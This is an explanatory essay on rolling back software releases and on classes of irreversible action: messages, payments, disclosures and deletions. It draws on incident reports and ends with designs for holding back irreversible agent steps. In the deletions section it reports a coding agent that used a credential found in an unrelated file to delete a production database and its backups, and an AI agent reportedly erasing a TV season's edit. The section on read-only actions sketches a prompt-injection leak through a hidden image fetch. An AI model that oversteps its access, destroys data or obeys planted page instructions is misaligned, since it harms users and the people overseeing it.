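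A false alarm can roll back a sound release and delay the releases queued behind it. Meta cut its false alarm rate from 12.1 to 2.7 percent in a year, partly by letting engineers test a new check on 30 days of past measurements. Loosening the checks would also have reduced false alarms, but would have let more faulty versions through.

A staged release catches only the faults that appear while engineers are monitoring it. On November 12, 2026, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft services failed around the world because of a faulty change that Microsoft had begun releasing in July. *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026) reports that the change had run worldwide for more than three months before heavier traffic and reduced server capacity exposed the fault. By then, engineers may have built other changes on top of it, which would make it harder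 to remove.

Another method, blue-green deployment, uses two complete copies of the system. While customers use the blue copy, engineers install and test the new version on the green one, then switch all traffic to green. To roll back, they switch the traffic back to blue, where the old version is still running. AWS describes this rollback as nearly instant, but the method doubles the cost of the servers while both copies exist, and stored data complicates the rollback. If the copies have separate databases, blue lacks the bookings customers made on green. If they share a database, the old version has to handle any data the new version wrote.

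Engineers can also install new code with a feature switch turned off, then turn it on for some or all users. Rolling back means turning the switch off again, which can take seconds because nobody has to reinstall anything. However, the old and new code both stay in the program, and both switch positions have to keep working.

### Why code goes back more easily than data

The airline can easily reinstall the old program because it still has an unchanged copy, but the database has kept changing. *You can't have a rollback button*, an engineer's essay, argues that a running web application doesn't really have versions, only a current state that includes its databases and everything else it interacts with.

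AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* describes how Amazon tries to ensure that it can roll back a deployment. The most common obstacle to a rollback at Amazon is a change in the format programs use to store data or exchange messages. For example, if a new version starts compressing the files it saves, the old version can't read them.

Suppose the airline's bookings table has a column named "price", and a release renames it "fare". The new program stores the 400-dollar price of the traveller's flight under "fare". An hour later, the airline discovers the double charges and reinstalls the old program, which queries the database for "price", gets an error, and can't read the price of any booking, old or new. In a staged release, the errors start before the rollback, because servers still running the old program fail as soon as the column is renamed.

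Renaming the column back would break any server still running the new program, so the airline would have to stop the whole system while it reverted the column and the program. Restoring a snapshot of the database would erase every booking made since the release.

The airline can avoid this by spreading the change over several stages and waiting after each one.

| Stage | Program reads | Program writes | Can the original program still run? |
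|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Add an empty "fare" column | price | price | Yes |
| 2. Write both columns, then copy older prices into "fare" | price | both | Yes |
| 3. Move readers to the new column | fare | both | Yes |
| 4. Stop writing the old column | fare | fare | No: new bookings have no price |
| 5. Delete the old column | fare | fare | No: the column no longer exists |

The new column must allow empty values, because the original program will keep adding bookings without a fare. The copying in stage 2 has to wait until every server writes both columns. Otherwise, a server running the original program could change a price after the copy, and "fare" would keep the outdated amount. If the airline goes back to the original program during stage 2 or 3, it has to repeat the copying before it tries again.

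The airline can no longer roll back to the original program once the new program, in stage 4, stores a booking only under "fare". The airline can still return to the stage 3 program, which reads "fare". After stage 5, the stage 3 program fails too, because it tries to write to "price".

A rename loses no information, so the airline could still create a new "price" column and fill it from "fare". That would be a compensation, and it could introduce mistakes of its own. If the release had instead rounded the fares to whole dollars, deleting the old column would have left the exact amounts only in a backup.

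Amazon often uses a shorter sequence of two releases. In AWS's example, a service needs to switch its stored data from the XML format to JSON. With the first release, every server can read both formats but still writes XML. With the second, the servers write JSON. Engineers can roll back either release on its own, but once the servers have written JSON, they can't roll back both, because the original program reads only XML. Amazon therefore usually waits a few days between the two releases. It also confirms that every server has received the first, since many deployment tools report success when only a minimum number have. The program must be able to read XML until engineers have converted every old file.

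This sequence avoids storing everything twice, but it gives up the original program earlier than the airline's stages do.

Incompatible messages can cause similar trouble even if the stored data stays the same. Suppose two servers signal to each other every five seconds, and each closes the connection if a signal is late. If a release lengthens the interval to ten seconds, servers still running the old version will close their connections to the updated ones. A rollback in stages creates the same mixture of versions and the same failures. Amazon's solution is to first make every server tolerate a ten-second gap, and only then lengthen the interval.

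Data can take much longer to recover than code, as it did in an outage at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, describe a new cleanup task that was supposed to delete only the customers' internet addresses due for removal. A mistake in its request gave it the complete list, and it began deleting everything. An engineer stopped the task after 50 minutes, at 18:46 UTC, but it had already taken about 1,100 blocks of addresses off the internet. Customers could restore many of these themselves through Cloudflare's control panel. About 300 blocks had also lost their settings, and Cloudflare's engineers didn't finish restoring those until 23:03, more than four hours after the task was stopped.

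### What studies of upgrades found

In *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021) examined 123 failures that occurred only during upgrades. They searched the bug trackers of eight widely used systems, including the database Cassandra and the file system HDFS, and picked cases at random from the results. At least two people analysed each case.

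Incompatibility between the old and new versions caused 77 of the 123 failures. About 60 percent of these involved stored data, and the rest involved network messages. In one HDFS case, the new version loaded a file index that an older version had saved, but left out part of the index when saving it again. The next attempt to load the index failed, and all the files were lost. Reinstalling the old version doesn't repair an index that the new version has damaged.

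Two-thirds of the failures affected all or most users, compared with 24 percent in an earlier study of failures in general. Of the 112 cases with enough information, 70 came to light only after the new version's release. Most would have been easy to reproduce, since nearly 90 percent didn't depend on timing and none needed more than three machines. But the developers' standard testing tools ran only one version at a time, so they couldn't find faults in the handover between versions.

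The sample probably contains too many severe cases. Zhang and colleagues note that users who got around a failure by returning to the old version may never have reported it. The study therefore can't show how often a rollback succeeds.

Similar faults were still turning up five years later. *UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that fills a system with varied test data, upgrades it and checks the result. In the latest stable versions of Cassandra, HDFS and the database HBase, the tool found 15 previously unknown incompatibilities in data formats. Six of them crash the whole group of machines, and four lose or corrupt data.

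Figures on rollbacks themselves are scarcer. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that engineers dealt with 15.2 percent of incidents by rollback, restoring earlier code in 8.9 percent of incidents and an earlier configuration in 6.3 percent. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested rollbacks after upgrades to the AI components of embodied agents, such as robots. When the experiment introduced disturbances after the upgrade, including sensor noise and delayed movements, 79.6 percent of the rollbacks succeeded. A failure rate of about one in five is high, but it comes from artificial disturbances and only 48 attempts per run, so it may not apply to an ordinary web service.

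Slack began rolling back faulty releases automatically in April 2024. By January 2025, its changes were causing 90 percent fewer hours of trouble for customers than in the worst quarter, from February to April 2024. The comparison overstates the effect of automatic rollback, because it starts from the peak and Slack was running many other safety projects at the same time. Still, Slack saw the large improvement only after automatic rollback began.

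### Knight Capital's rollback

On August 1, 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars after a faulty release, and an attempted rollback made the problem worse. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the incident in an order against the company, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight used eight servers to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the stock exchanges. A new version of the software added support for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was starting that day. Knight's programmers marked orders for the programme with a reused flag, which had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005, programmers had moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and nobody had tested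 the function since.

Knight installed the new version in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. When trading began, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept buying and selling without checking whether it had already filled the customers' orders.

While the system kept trading, Knight's staff looked for the cause and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. New flagged orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. Within about 45 minutes, Knight had made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

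The staff had restored the old program, but customers were now sending orders for the new programme. Before that morning there had been no such orders to activate Power Peg, so the old program had been harmless. A safe rollback would also have had to block the flagged orders. Disconnecting the servers from the market would have stopped the trading even before anyone understood the fault, and the SEC criticised Knight for giving its staff no clear guidance on when to do that. By then neither measure could have cancelled the completed trades, which left Knight with unwanted positions worth billions of dollars.

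A test that removed the new code from a server and then sent that server a flagged order could have revealed the danger. Amazon runs this kind of rollback test before a release. According to AWS, engineers install the new version on half the servers in a test environment, then on all of them, and then restore the old version by the same steps, with simulated traffic running throughout. The test environment has to resemble the real one. Amazon once missed a fault because each service in the test had only one server, so the old and new versions never ran side by side.

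Such tests are needed because the state after a rollback may differ from the state before the release, according to a paper on Amazon's database DynamoDB quoted by Willison (2022). Slack also found that engineers put off using an unfamiliar rollback tool because they feared making the problem worse. It recommends using the tool often, including when nothing is wrong.

### Cloudflare's kill switch

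Turning a feature off can also cause an outage. On December 5, 2025, Cloudflare's engineers disabled an internal testing tool with a kill switch, a feature switch meant for turning off faulty rules quickly. They had used it in earlier incidents, but never on this type of rule. The program skipped the rule as intended, then crashed when it looked for the rule's result. The customers affected accounted for about 28 percent of the web traffic that Cloudflare handled. Cloudflare (2025) published these times:

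| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:47 | Engineers make the change |
| 08:48 | The change has reached the whole network |
| 08:50 | Automatic alerts report the failure |
| 09:11 | Engineers reverse the change |
| 09:12 | All traffic is back to normal |

The rollback took effect within about a minute, but 21 minutes passed between the alert and the decision to roll back. Distributing changes faster would have saved almost no time, whereas an automatic rollback could have removed most of the delay.

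Releasing the setting gradually would have limited the damage. Cloudflare released new programs that way, but the system that carried this setting sent it to every server within seconds. Google had a similar failure in June 2025. According to its incident report, quoted in Willison (2025), a policy record with blank fields reached every region within seconds and crashed the program that read it. Bad data can crash a program just as bad code can, so data should be released gradually too.

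### CrowdStrike's correction

CrowdStrike sells security software for Windows computers. It released new versions in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But files describing the latest forms of attack went to all customers at once. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company released a faulty file of this kind at 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27.

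CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a file that required the program to check 21 values when the program supplied only 20. Trying to read the 21st value crashed Windows. Earlier tests missed the mismatch because their files allowed any value in the 21st position, so the program never read that value.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that connected after 05:27. By then, the update had crashed about 8.5 million machines around the world, according to Han and colleagues. Part of CrowdStrike's software loads early when Windows starts, so a computer that already had the file could crash again before it downloaded the corrected one. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* gave customers a workaround for computers that could not stay online long enough to receive the corrected file. The number of machines online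 did not return to about 99 percent of its usual level until July 29, ten days after the update.

The correction could reach only a running computer, and the fault made computers crash. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases with rollback for these files, and it promised to test rollbacks. Staged releases would reduce the number of computers that crash, but they wouldn't help one that had already crashed. That computer would need a way to roll back without a download, such as loading a saved copy of the previous file after a failed start.

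Cloudflare has adopted this approach for many of its servers. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange*, a server that can't read a new configuration now keeps using the last one that worked, where possible. The company also found that its engineers relied on its own network to reach their repair tools, so a network-wide outage could lock them out. It built backup access to 18 important services, and more than 200 employees practised using it on April 7, 2026.

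## Actions that cannot be compensated

If a faulty software release makes an airline's booking system charge passengers twice, the airline can refund them. If the same release had emailed every passenger's home address and travel dates to a stranger, a refund would not undo the disclosure. The airline could apologise and ask the stranger to delete the list, but the stranger would still know which homes would soon be empty.

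### Why some actions have no way back

An action is irreversible for a person or program if nothing they can do afterwards will restore the earlier state or adequately make up for the change. The same action may be reversible for someone else. For example, a customer who empties an online folder may be unable to recover the files, while the company that runs the servers still has a copy.

Five causes account for most cases:

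- Somebody has learned something. If the email to the three colleagues mentions a confidential meeting, a second email can ask them to keep quiet, but they will still know about it.
- Another party controls the thing. The trip program can't take 300 dollars out of the hotel's account. The hotel has to return the money, or somebody with power over the hotel has to make it do so.
- Somebody has used up the value. A hotel that has spent the money and gone bankrupt may be willing to refund it but unable to.
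- A deadline has passed. After the last day for cancellations, the hotel keeps the full price even if the room stays empty.
- The only copy is gone. If the traveller deletes the only photograph of a damaged rental car, nobody can produce another one after the repair.

When a missed deadline or a loss of control prevents compensation, the obstacle depends on rules, and people can make exceptions to rules. A hotel may waive its cancellation fee for a traveller with a broken leg, and a court can order a company to hand over money. But neither a waiver nor a court order can restore a photograph once every copy has been deleted.

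### A scale of recoverability

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for AI agents that operate ordinary applications by clicking and typing. It sorts the agent's actions into reversible, compensatable and irreversible ones. Ticking a box in an unsubmitted form is reversible. Sending a mistaken notification is compensatable, because the agent can send a cancellation after it. Deleting an account's archives and completing a financial settlement are irreversible. When the user asks for a rollback, the system shows which steps it can take back and marks the ones it can't.

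The scale below also separates quick reversals from slow ones, because losing data for three days disrupts a company much more than losing it for a minute.

| Level | What someone can do afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully reversible | Restore the earlier state at almost no cost | Untick a box in an unsent form |
| Reversible at a cost | Restore the earlier state with work, money or delay | Restore a deleted database from a complete backup |
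| Compensable with residue | Counteract the action, but something remains | Cancel the hotel and get back 250 of 300 dollars |
| Irreversible | Neither restore the earlier state nor make up for the change | Publish the name of a secret informant |

An action can move along this scale while nobody touches it, as a booking does when its cancellation deadline passes.

How fully an action can be compensated also depends on who has the authority to undo it. The trip program can only ask the hotel to waive the 50-dollar fee, while the hotel's manager can waive it directly. Programs often have permission to do something but not to undo it. This easily happens by accident, because whoever sets up the permissions is thinking about the task and not about how to reverse it.

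Whether an action can be undone also depends on preparation. A team can restore a deleted database in an hour if it has a recent backup and has practised restoring it, but without a backup, the deletion can put a company out of business.

A fixed label for each type of action will therefore sometimes be wrong. Yang and colleagues list the deletion of archives as irreversible, although a hosting company with a second copy could restore them. "Irreversible" is still the better default for an agent, because the user has to answer an unnecessary question if it is wrong, but can lose the archive if a label of "reversible" is wrong.

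### Messages

A sender can stop a message only while a system under the sender's control still holds it. Gmail's "undo send" works by waiting up to 30 seconds before sending the message. Microsoft's Outlook can recall a message after delivery, but only from mailboxes in the sender's organisation. To remove it from anyone else's mailbox, the sender needs help from the recipient or their mail provider.

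Deleting a message achieves little once someone has read it. The sender can issue a correction, but it works only if the same people read and believe it before they act on the original.

On January 13, 2018, during a drill at Hawaii's Emergency Management Agency, an employee who believed that a missile attack was under way sent a false alert to phones, televisions and radios across the state. It told people to take shelter from an incoming ballistic missile and said that this was not a drill. The *Preliminary Report* (2018) of the FCC, the US communications regulator, covers the incident, and *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* (Murthy, Krishna and colleagues, 2019) studies the public's reaction.

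| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The agency sends the false alert |
| 8:12 | It cancels the alert, which stops further transmissions |
| 8:20 | It posts a correction on social media |
| 8:45 | It sends a correction through the alert system |

The cancellation at 8:12 did nothing for people who had already seen the alert. The correction at 8:20 reached only people looking at social media. Most people had received the alert without looking for it, and a correction took 38 minutes to reach them in the same way. In a later survey, 28 percent of respondents had at first believed the alert, and another 45 percent had been unsure.

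The delay happened mostly because the state was unprepared. The Hawaii Department of Defense's *Preparedness Report* (2018) explains that the alert system had no way to send a false-alarm message, so staff had to create a new event code during the confusion. The department's *FAQs related to the ballistic missile false alert* (2018) says that the agency later installed a cancellation command that staff can trigger within seconds of an error. If it works as described, a future false alert might frighten people for a minute or two instead of 38, but some of them would still do something dangerous in that time.

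The correction had effects of its own. Murthy and colleagues collected Twitter posts, excluding reposts, and found 5,880 from the 38 minutes before the correction and 8,650 from the 38 minutes after it. Before the correction, people tried to make sense of the alert, passed it on, asked whether it was real and expressed fear. Mistrust of the authorities became a theme only after the correction, when some people asked how they could believe the next alert.

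The concern that people would ignore a real warning is reasonable, although Twitter posts can't show how many would. Another message can't fully resolve that concern, because it would come from the agency that people had stopped trusting. The Hawaii Department of Defense itself wrote that the event had severely damaged public trust.

### Payments

A payment is easier to compensate for than a disclosure of information, because an equal sum can replace the money. Whether the payer gets the money back depends mainly on the payment method.

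| Payment | Way back | Usual time limit | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card purchase | Refund, or a dispute through the cardholder's bank | About 120 days for many disputes | The seller, or the banks under the card network's rules |
| Direct debit in euros | Refund from the payer's bank | Eight weeks, with no reason needed | Nobody else |
| Mistaken payment through ACH, the US system for batches of bank transfers | Reversal by the sender | Five banking days | Nobody, but the money has to be in the account still |
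| Wire transfer | Request for return | None after settlement | The recipient, or a court |
| Bitcoin transfer | New payment from the recipient | None after confirmation | The recipient |

A transfer becomes final between the banks when it settles. After that, the payer's bank can't withdraw it, and any repayment is a new payment in the other direction. If the trip program pays the airline by card, the traveller has months to dispute a charge for a flight the airline never provided. If it pays by wire and the airline refuses a refund, the traveller may have to sue.

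A seller who receives a final payment can ship the goods without worrying that the payment will be reversed. The longer a payer can take money back, the longer the recipient is at risk, so a payment system can't make all transfers reversible without shifting some of the losses to recipients.

Citibank learned in 2020 that a bank can't be sure of reversing a mistaken payment. On August 11, it meant to pass on $7.8 million in interest from the cosmetics company Revlon to Revlon's lenders. But staff had filled in a screen of the bank's loan software incorrectly, so Citibank also sent the lenders nearly $900 million of its own money. Three people had approved the payment, which was about the whole amount Revlon owed the lenders on a loan not due until 2023.

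Citibank noticed the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned it, but others kept about 500 million dollars, arguing that they had received only what Revlon owed them. In February 2021, a federal court in New York agreed. Under New York law, a creditor can keep a mistaken payment of a debt if it didn't know about the mistake when it received the money.

In September 2022, an appeals court overturned the decision. It held that the lenders had seen enough warning signs that they should have asked questions first, and that the rule didn't protect them anyway because the debt wasn't due yet.

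The transfer was final in August 2020 and stayed final throughout those two years, while the dispute was about who was entitled to the money. A programmer who had to classify this payment in advance could not have known whether Citibank could get the money back, since two courts disagreed about it. Citibank was also fortunate that the recipients were investment firms, which a court could find and order to pay. A judgment against a fraudster who has already emptied the account may recover nothing.

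On a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, there is usually no bank or operator that can reverse a payment. A payer can sometimes replace a Bitcoin transfer while it is waiting to enter the ledger. Once the transfer is in the ledger and later entries have built on it, only the holder of the recipient's secret key can send the money back. If the payer mistyped the address, it may be that nobody holds that key.

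The permanence of a blockchain ledger depends on the people who run its software. In June 2016, an attacker exploited a programming error to take about 3.6 million ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, from an investment fund called The DAO. In July, most of the network adopted new software that moved the ether to an account from which the investors could withdraw it. A minority refused, and their version of the ledger continues as Ethereum Classic. Reversing the theft required most of the network to act together, and someone who loses 400 dollars to a typing error can't expect that.

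### Disclosures

The owner of a leaked password can make it worthless by setting a new one, because whoever controls the system that checks the password can have it reject the old one. Nobody can do the same for a leaked date of birth, a medical diagnosis or the fact that a person once worked for a foreign army.

Even when leaked secrets can be replaced, attackers can misuse them until their owners do so. In October 2026, attackers broke into Railway, a company that hosts other firms' applications and databases. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) states that they got in at 07:28 UTC on October 20 and that Railway's engineers noticed them six and a half hours later. The attackers obtained and decrypted settings from at most 1.85 percent of customers' workspaces, or about 100,000. Such settings often include passwords and the keys that programs use to access paid services.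 TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* reports that the stolen keys led to about 740,000 dollars in unauthorised use of AI services.

Replacing a secret is also easy to do badly. In *Railway's security incident*, advice from the database company Prisma to its customers, Datta (2026) warns that creating a new database password doesn't disable the old one. A developer who switches the application to the new password will see everything working, while a thief with the old password can still read and change the whole database. Disabling the old password doesn't retrieve any records the thief has already copied.

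In February 2022, an official at the British Ministry of Defence emailed a spreadsheet to people outside the government, apparently believing that it contained about 150 names. In fact it held the details of about 18,700 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, many because their work with British forces had put them at risk from the Taliban. The ministry learned of the leak only in August 2023, when someone posted part of the list on Facebook.

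The government obtained a court order that banned all reporting of the leak and of the order itself until July 2025. The order may have slowed the spread of the list, but it couldn't retrieve any copies. The government also set up a secret scheme to bring some of the people on the list to Britain with their families, at an estimated total cost of about 850 million pounds. That is roughly 45,000 pounds for each applicant on the list, although the scheme covered only a minority of them. The estimate is uncertain because the ministry didn't keep separate accounts for the scheme.

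Moving a family out of the Taliban's reach is meant to compensate for the consequences of the disclosure, but it doesn't make the list secret again. It was possible only because the people who might use the list couldn't act everywhere. A review for the government later concluded that the list alone was unlikely to make someone a target, since the Taliban had other sources of information. If that is right, the government spent part of the money on a danger smaller than it had feared. It couldn't have found this out in 2023, because nobody could tell who had a copy or what they meant to do with it.

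Taking back a disclosure completely requires the cooperation of everyone who holds a copy, and usually there is no list of those people. Software also makes copies that their holders may not know about. *Always-On Agents* points out that a record deleted from an AI agent's memory can survive in material the agent derived from it, such as a summary. An agent that has read a confidential file by mistake may therefore keep using its contents after the user has deleted both the file and the conversation.

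### Why read-only actions can have effects

Designers often let a program read freely and restrict only the actions that change something. This protects the data the program reads, but the request itself also reveals information. If the trip program asks a hotel for prices on particular dates under the employer's corporate account, the hotel learns that someone from that company may be coming. If a lawyer's program searches an outside database for "merger" and the names of two companies, the search gives the database's owner valuable information even if it finds nothing.

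An attacker can use a read request to leak data irreversibly. Suppose an agent can read a customer's file and load web pages. One page contains a hidden instruction to fetch a picture from the attacker's server, at an address that ends in the customer's account number. If the agent obeys, it has only read a picture and the customer's file is unchanged, but the account number is now in the attacker's server log, where the agent can't delete it.

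Some reads also change the thing they read. Opening a single-use link can use it up, and a lender's check on a borrower's credit record can leave an entry that other lenders see. To judge whether a read is harmless, a designer needs to know who receives the request, what it contains and whether the recipient records it. A query to the company's own database may be harmless, but typing the same words into a public search engine sends them to an outside company that may record them.

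### Deletions

Deleting data often removes only the entry that records where the data is. The data stays on the disk until the system reuses the space, and copies may exist in backups. A deletion becomes irreversible when the last usable copy disappears, which can be seconds or years after the command.

Backups expire too. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly backups for 27 days and monthly backups for 89 days, according to its documentation page *Backups*. A customer who uses all three schedules but discovers only after 90 days that a program deleted some records will have no scheduled backup from before the deletion.

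Keeping deleted data for longer gives people more time to reverse an accidental deletion, but an intruder can steal the retained copies, and someone who deletes a private letter generally wants it to be unrecoverable. Organisations therefore have to decide how long a deletion should remain reversible, and the best period for a booking database may be wrong for medical records.

The best-documented recent case involves PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane) gives the founder's account. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage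 at Railway. It looked for a credential, found one in an unrelated file and sent the deletion request.

The volume contained the production database, including the rental companies' bookings. The deletion took nine seconds. It also erased the backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume.

Aquino (2026) reports in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* that the volume had the same name in staging and production. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of what led to the action, but the shared name at least makes the confusion plausible.

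What PocketOS could recover changed over the following days.

| Day | What PocketOS had |
|---|---|
| Friday, after the deletion | A backup that was three months old |
| Saturday | The old backup, plus bookings that staff and customers were piecing together from payment records, calendars and emails |
| Monday, April 27 | The deleted database, which Railway had recovered |

*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the data was restored "apparently in full", and Railway also said the customer had all its data back. News stories from the first weekend that call the data permanently lost are therefore out of date.

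Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Besides the backups that customers schedule, the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure or natural disaster. Abdelwahab also explains that the deletion request had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in Railway's control panel. He doesn't specify which copy the engineers restored, but in either case a usable copy had survived where neither Crane nor the agent could reach it.

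The agent had a credential that could destroy the database but no command that could restore it, so it couldn't undo the deletion. As far as Crane could tell on Saturday, PocketOS couldn't undo it either. Railway could, with some effort, although more than 30 hours after the deletion the company still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

The recovery on Monday did not undo what had happened on Saturday, when people arrived at rental counters to pick up cars and the staff had no record of them. Newer customers were missing from the restored backup but still existed in the payment system, which went on billing them. Restoring any old snapshot produces this mismatch if outside systems have changed since it was taken. The recovered database must have created another mismatch, since the rental companies had spent the weekend entering bookings into the restored backup.

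The deletion would have been easy to reverse if the agent had used Railway's control panel. Railway kept volumes deleted there for 48 hours and offered an undo button, but the agent used an older programming interface that deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both.

Crane had created the credential to manage web addresses and wrote that every Railway credential of this kind had full power over the account. Abdelwahab said that Railway did offer credentials with fewer permissions, but that the page for creating them didn't make clear which to choose. Both agree that this credential could delete the production database and that nobody at PocketOS had intended it to.

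Other customers can't count on a similar rescue. In *Database Recovery*, a thread on Railway's support forum, persone950 reported deleting a production database by mistake, with no backup, and asked about the company's disaster copies. Railway's support bot replied that the company doesn't recover data that customers have deleted themselves. A copy may still have existed, but a plan that depends on someone else's copy needs their promise to restore it, which PocketOS also lacked.

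Deleted work can sometimes be made again even if no copy survives. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described the loss of a finished season of the Swedish version of *The Challenge*, a sports competition programme. Sources of the newspaper Aftonbladet blamed an AI agent with access to the production server, while the broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor". The backup had failed too, but the editors could cut the season again because the raw footage was not on that server and survived. They still lost months of work and the broadcast date.

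### The four classes compared

| | Messages | Payments | Disclosures | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What closes the way back | Someone reads the message and acts on it | The transfer settles, and the recipient spends the money | Someone copies or remembers the information | The last usable copy disappears |
| Typical time limit | Seconds before sending; afterwards, until someone reads it | Months for cards; none after settlement for wires | None once a copy is out | Until the system reuses the space or the backups expire |
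| Whose help is needed | The recipients or their mail provider | The recipient, the banks or a court | Everyone who holds a copy | Whoever holds a surviving copy |
| What the actor can still do | Send a correction through the same channel | Ask for a refund, dispute the charge or sue | Replace passwords and keys; protect the people affected | Restore a copy, or recreate the data from other records |
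| Documented case | Hawaii: 38 minutes until the correction went out through the alert system | Citibank: about 500 million dollars in dispute for two years | Afghan list: an estimated 850 million pounds for relocation | PocketOS: data back after three days |

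## Holding back irreversible steps until the rest has succeeded

The trip program can't undo an email once the three colleagues have read it, so its best protection is to send none until the trip is certain. It can put the emails last, or it can queue an irreversible step whenever one comes up and release it once nothing earlier can fail. A gated step is one the system holds back in this way until stated conditions are met.

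Databases can also hold back what Gray called "real" actions. Course notes from Temple University describe a system that delays printing and cash withdrawals until it has decided to commit.

### What the right order saves

In the trip's original order, the program books the hotel before the car. Suppose the car company refuses 10 percent of requests and the other companies never refuse. Out of 100 trips, the program cancels ten hotel bookings at 50 dollars each and loses 500 dollars, an average of 5 dollars per trip. If it books the car first, any refusal comes before there is a hotel booking to cancel, so it pays no fees.

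The choice is less obvious if both bookings have a cancellation fee and either can fail. If the program books the hotel first, it pays the hotel's fee only when the hotel accepts and the car company then refuses. If f is a booking's cancellation fee, p is its chance of failure, and the failures are independent, booking the hotel first costs f(hotel) × (1 − p(hotel)) × p(car) on average, and booking the car first costs f(car) × (1 − p(car)) × p(hotel).

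| Hotel: fee and chance of refusal | Car: fee and chance of refusal | Average fee, hotel first | Average fee, car first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 dollars, 0% | None, 10% | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| 50 dollars, 2% | 20 dollars, 10% | 4.90 | 0.36 |
| 50 dollars, 10% | 20 dollars, 1% | 0.45 | 1.98 |

In the last row, the hotel should go first despite its higher fee because it is much more likely to refuse. With more than two steps, the program pays the least on average if it runs them in increasing order of f × (1 − p) / p.

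An email has no cancellation fee to put into this formula. If the program sent the emails before it tried to book the car, ten trips out of 100 would leave three people expecting a trip that isn't happening. One might be unaffected, while another might already have moved a client meeting. The traveller can't estimate that harm in advance, but sending the emails last avoids it whatever its size. The only drawback is a short wait. The answer changes if the wait itself could do harm, for example if a colleague has to reserve a meeting room before the office closes.

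Putting the irreversible steps last works if the programmer knows the steps beforehand. An AI agent chooses its next tool as it goes along, so it may write to the colleagues before it looks for a car. For an agent, queueing the irreversible steps until the rest have succeeded is more dependable than relying on a good order.

### The outbox table

A queue in a program's memory is lost if the program crashes. The transactional outbox, which services in a saga can use to announce their changes, keeps the queue in a database table instead.

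With an outbox, the trip program waits until it has all three confirmations. Then, in one transaction, it records the last confirmation and stores the three emails in the outbox table. A separate process, the relay, reads the table, sends each email and marks it as sent.

| When the crash happens | What the database contains afterwards | What the recipients get |
|---|---|---|
| Before the commit | Neither the confirmation nor the emails | Nothing |
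| After the commit, before the relay sends an email | The email, unsent | The email, once the relay restarts |
| After the relay sends it, before it marks it as sent | The email, apparently unsent | The email twice |
| After the relay marks it as sent | The email, sent | The email once |

Sending someone the same email about a trip twice is harmless. If the outbox contained payment orders, the bank would have to recognise duplicates to avoid paying twice.

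According to *Pattern: Transactional outbox*, a page on Richardson's reference site, the relay also has to preserve the order of the messages. If the traveller cancels a minute after booking, the cancellation message must not arrive before the booking message. The outbox protects only messages that programmers remember to put in it.

The database guarantees only that it stores both the emails and the program's own record, or neither. It doesn't check whether the airline, the hotel and the car company have all confirmed, so the program has to do that before it stores the emails.

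### The undo button that waits

Gmail's "undo send" is also a queue, but it releases each message after a set delay. Leggett (2009), in *New in Labs*, announced it with a delay of five seconds and guessed that this would catch most messages people regretted sending. Five seconds was still the default when Levine (2023), in *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*, explained how to lengthen the delay.

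A fixed delay suits people who notice a mistake just after clicking, but the trip program can't detect a problem until the car company responds. If the response takes 40 seconds and the program delays its emails by only 30, it will already have sent them.

The two kinds of queue also behave differently after a crash. If the user's browser crashes during the delay, Gmail sends the message anyway. This default suits email because people mean to send nearly everything they send. A gated step stays in the queue until its conditions are met, so if the trip program crashes, the emails are delayed and can't go out early.

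### How Atomix releases a held step

Atomix, a system for AI agents that Mohammadi and colleagues presented in February 2026, extends the queue to tools of any kind. Every call to a tool passes through that tool's adapter, a small piece of code that reports to Atomix what the call reads or might change and which class of effect it has.

| Class of effect | Example | When the agent calls the tool | On commit | On abort |
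|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, possibly at a cost | Hotel booking | The tool runs immediately | The booking stands | Atomix cancels it |
| Bufferable | Change to a local file | Atomix stores the change | Atomix applies it | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible | Email | Atomix holds the call | Atomix sends it | Atomix discards it |

For the trip, the process runs as follows.

1. Atomix opens a transaction and gives it a number. Later transactions get higher numbers.
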